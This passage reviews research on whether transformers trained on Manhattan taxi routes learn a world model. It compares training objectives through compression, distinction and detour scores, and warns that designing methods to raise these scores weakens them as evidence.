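Zhong and colleagues tried to improve models trained on shortest paths. They started from multi-token prediction, which they expected to make the network's representations of prefixes with similar futures more alike. But this can also strengthen steps that never occur in the data. In a toy model trained only on the trips A→C→E and B→D→E, predicting two steps ahead also strengthened the step from A to D, because C and D both lead to E.

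Their method, latent semantic enhancement, adds two losses to discourage such shortcuts. One pulls the network's forecast for a later step towards the latent vector that the network produces at that step. The other pulls the forecast towards the correct token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the network's input. Unlike in next-latent prediction, the forecast doesn't use the tokens between the current step and the later one.

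These are their Manhattan results with a horizon of eight tokens:

| Objective | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Random detours (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 0.692 |
| Multi-token | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 0.716 |
| Multi-token with enhancement | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 0.733 |

Compared with ordinary training, the full method raised compression and detour success by about two standard errors each. The clearest change was a decline of about 3.5 standard errors in distinction precision. With a horizon of four tokens, the decline was smaller (0.327), and compression still reached 0.135.

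The detour score is fairly high because the test includes few detours. With detours on 1% of moves, about 68% of 38-move routes contain none, so a model that failed after every detour would still score about 0.68. By this estimate, the enhanced model recovered in at most about one in six of the routes that contained a detour. Its compression score of 0.143 is also far below the 0.50 that Vafa and colleagues got with ordinary training on random walks.

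### Comparing published scores

The three projects use the same street map and names for their scores, but their experiments differ in several ways:

| | Vafa and colleagues, random-walk model | Teoh and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | Random walks | Random walks | Shortest paths |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 6 | 30 |
| Layers × width | 48 × 1,600 | 48 × 384 | 12 × 768 |
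| Detours | Random and adversarial, up to 75% | Random, 75% | Random, 1% |

Next-latent prediction has a compression score of 0.71, which is 0.21 higher than the 2024 score of 0.50. At most 0.06 of that gain comes from the objective, because the ordinary model in the next-latent project scored 0.65. With the original code, the large 2024 model and the next-latent model differ by only 0.03.

Zhong and colleagues' written definition of compression allows partial credit, but their code probably used the original all-or-nothing rule. Their standard errors are as large as they would be if every pair scored either 0 or 1, and their baseline of 0.108 is close to the original 0.10.

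The safest comparison is between models that one team has run through the same code on the same trips. Crediting a gain to a new training objective also requires an ordinary model with the same architecture, data and number of training passes.

### Training towards the test

Once researchers design training methods to raise these scores, the scores become weaker evidence about the world model. A loss that makes latent vectors more alike can do so for different states as well as equivalent ones. Zhong and colleagues saw this on an artificial street network when they kept the loss on latent vectors but dropped the loss on token embeddings. With a horizon of two tokens, the average similarity between vectors for the same position and destination rose from 0.30 with plain multi-token prediction to 0.81. For different positions and destinations, it rose from 0.04 to 0.68. Comparing only equivalent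 states would have shown a large improvement and missed this second increase.

The street probe has a related problem because it tests whether the activations before a move predict the next intersection's vector, and next-latent prediction trains the network to do something close to that. The probe's higher score may reflect a better map, but success on adversarial detours is more independent evidence, and it barely changed.

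New training data can have the same effect. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on rides that are still far from their destination after many moves, where the failures are concentrated. That would be sensible for a navigation system and would probably raise all the scores. But the benchmark would no longer show how well the model handles unfamiliar rides, so the experimenter would have to keep some other kind of difficult ride out of the training data.

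Several checks could expose a model that has merely adapted to the test. Every compression score should be reported with a distinction score, preferably one measured on pairs of neighbouring intersections or pairs that differ only in their destination, because a model that merges states would fail to distinguish them. Counting the illegal moves in the compression test's own continuations would show whether the model is consistent about streets that don't exist. A model trained with random detours should also be tested on adversarial detours, or against an opponent that searches for illegal replies, as in the chess experiments.

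Next-latent prediction also helped outside taxi routes. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target, it solved 58.7% of problems with unseen targets when used with an eight-step horizon, compared with 57.3% for multi-token prediction and 33.1% for ordinary training. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy on standard benchmarks only from 58.8% to 59.2%. However, Teoh and colleagues chose some of the method's settings separately for each task. A stricter check would be to choose all the settings on Manhattan and keep them unchanged while training and testing on another city, with an ordinary next-token model for comparison.
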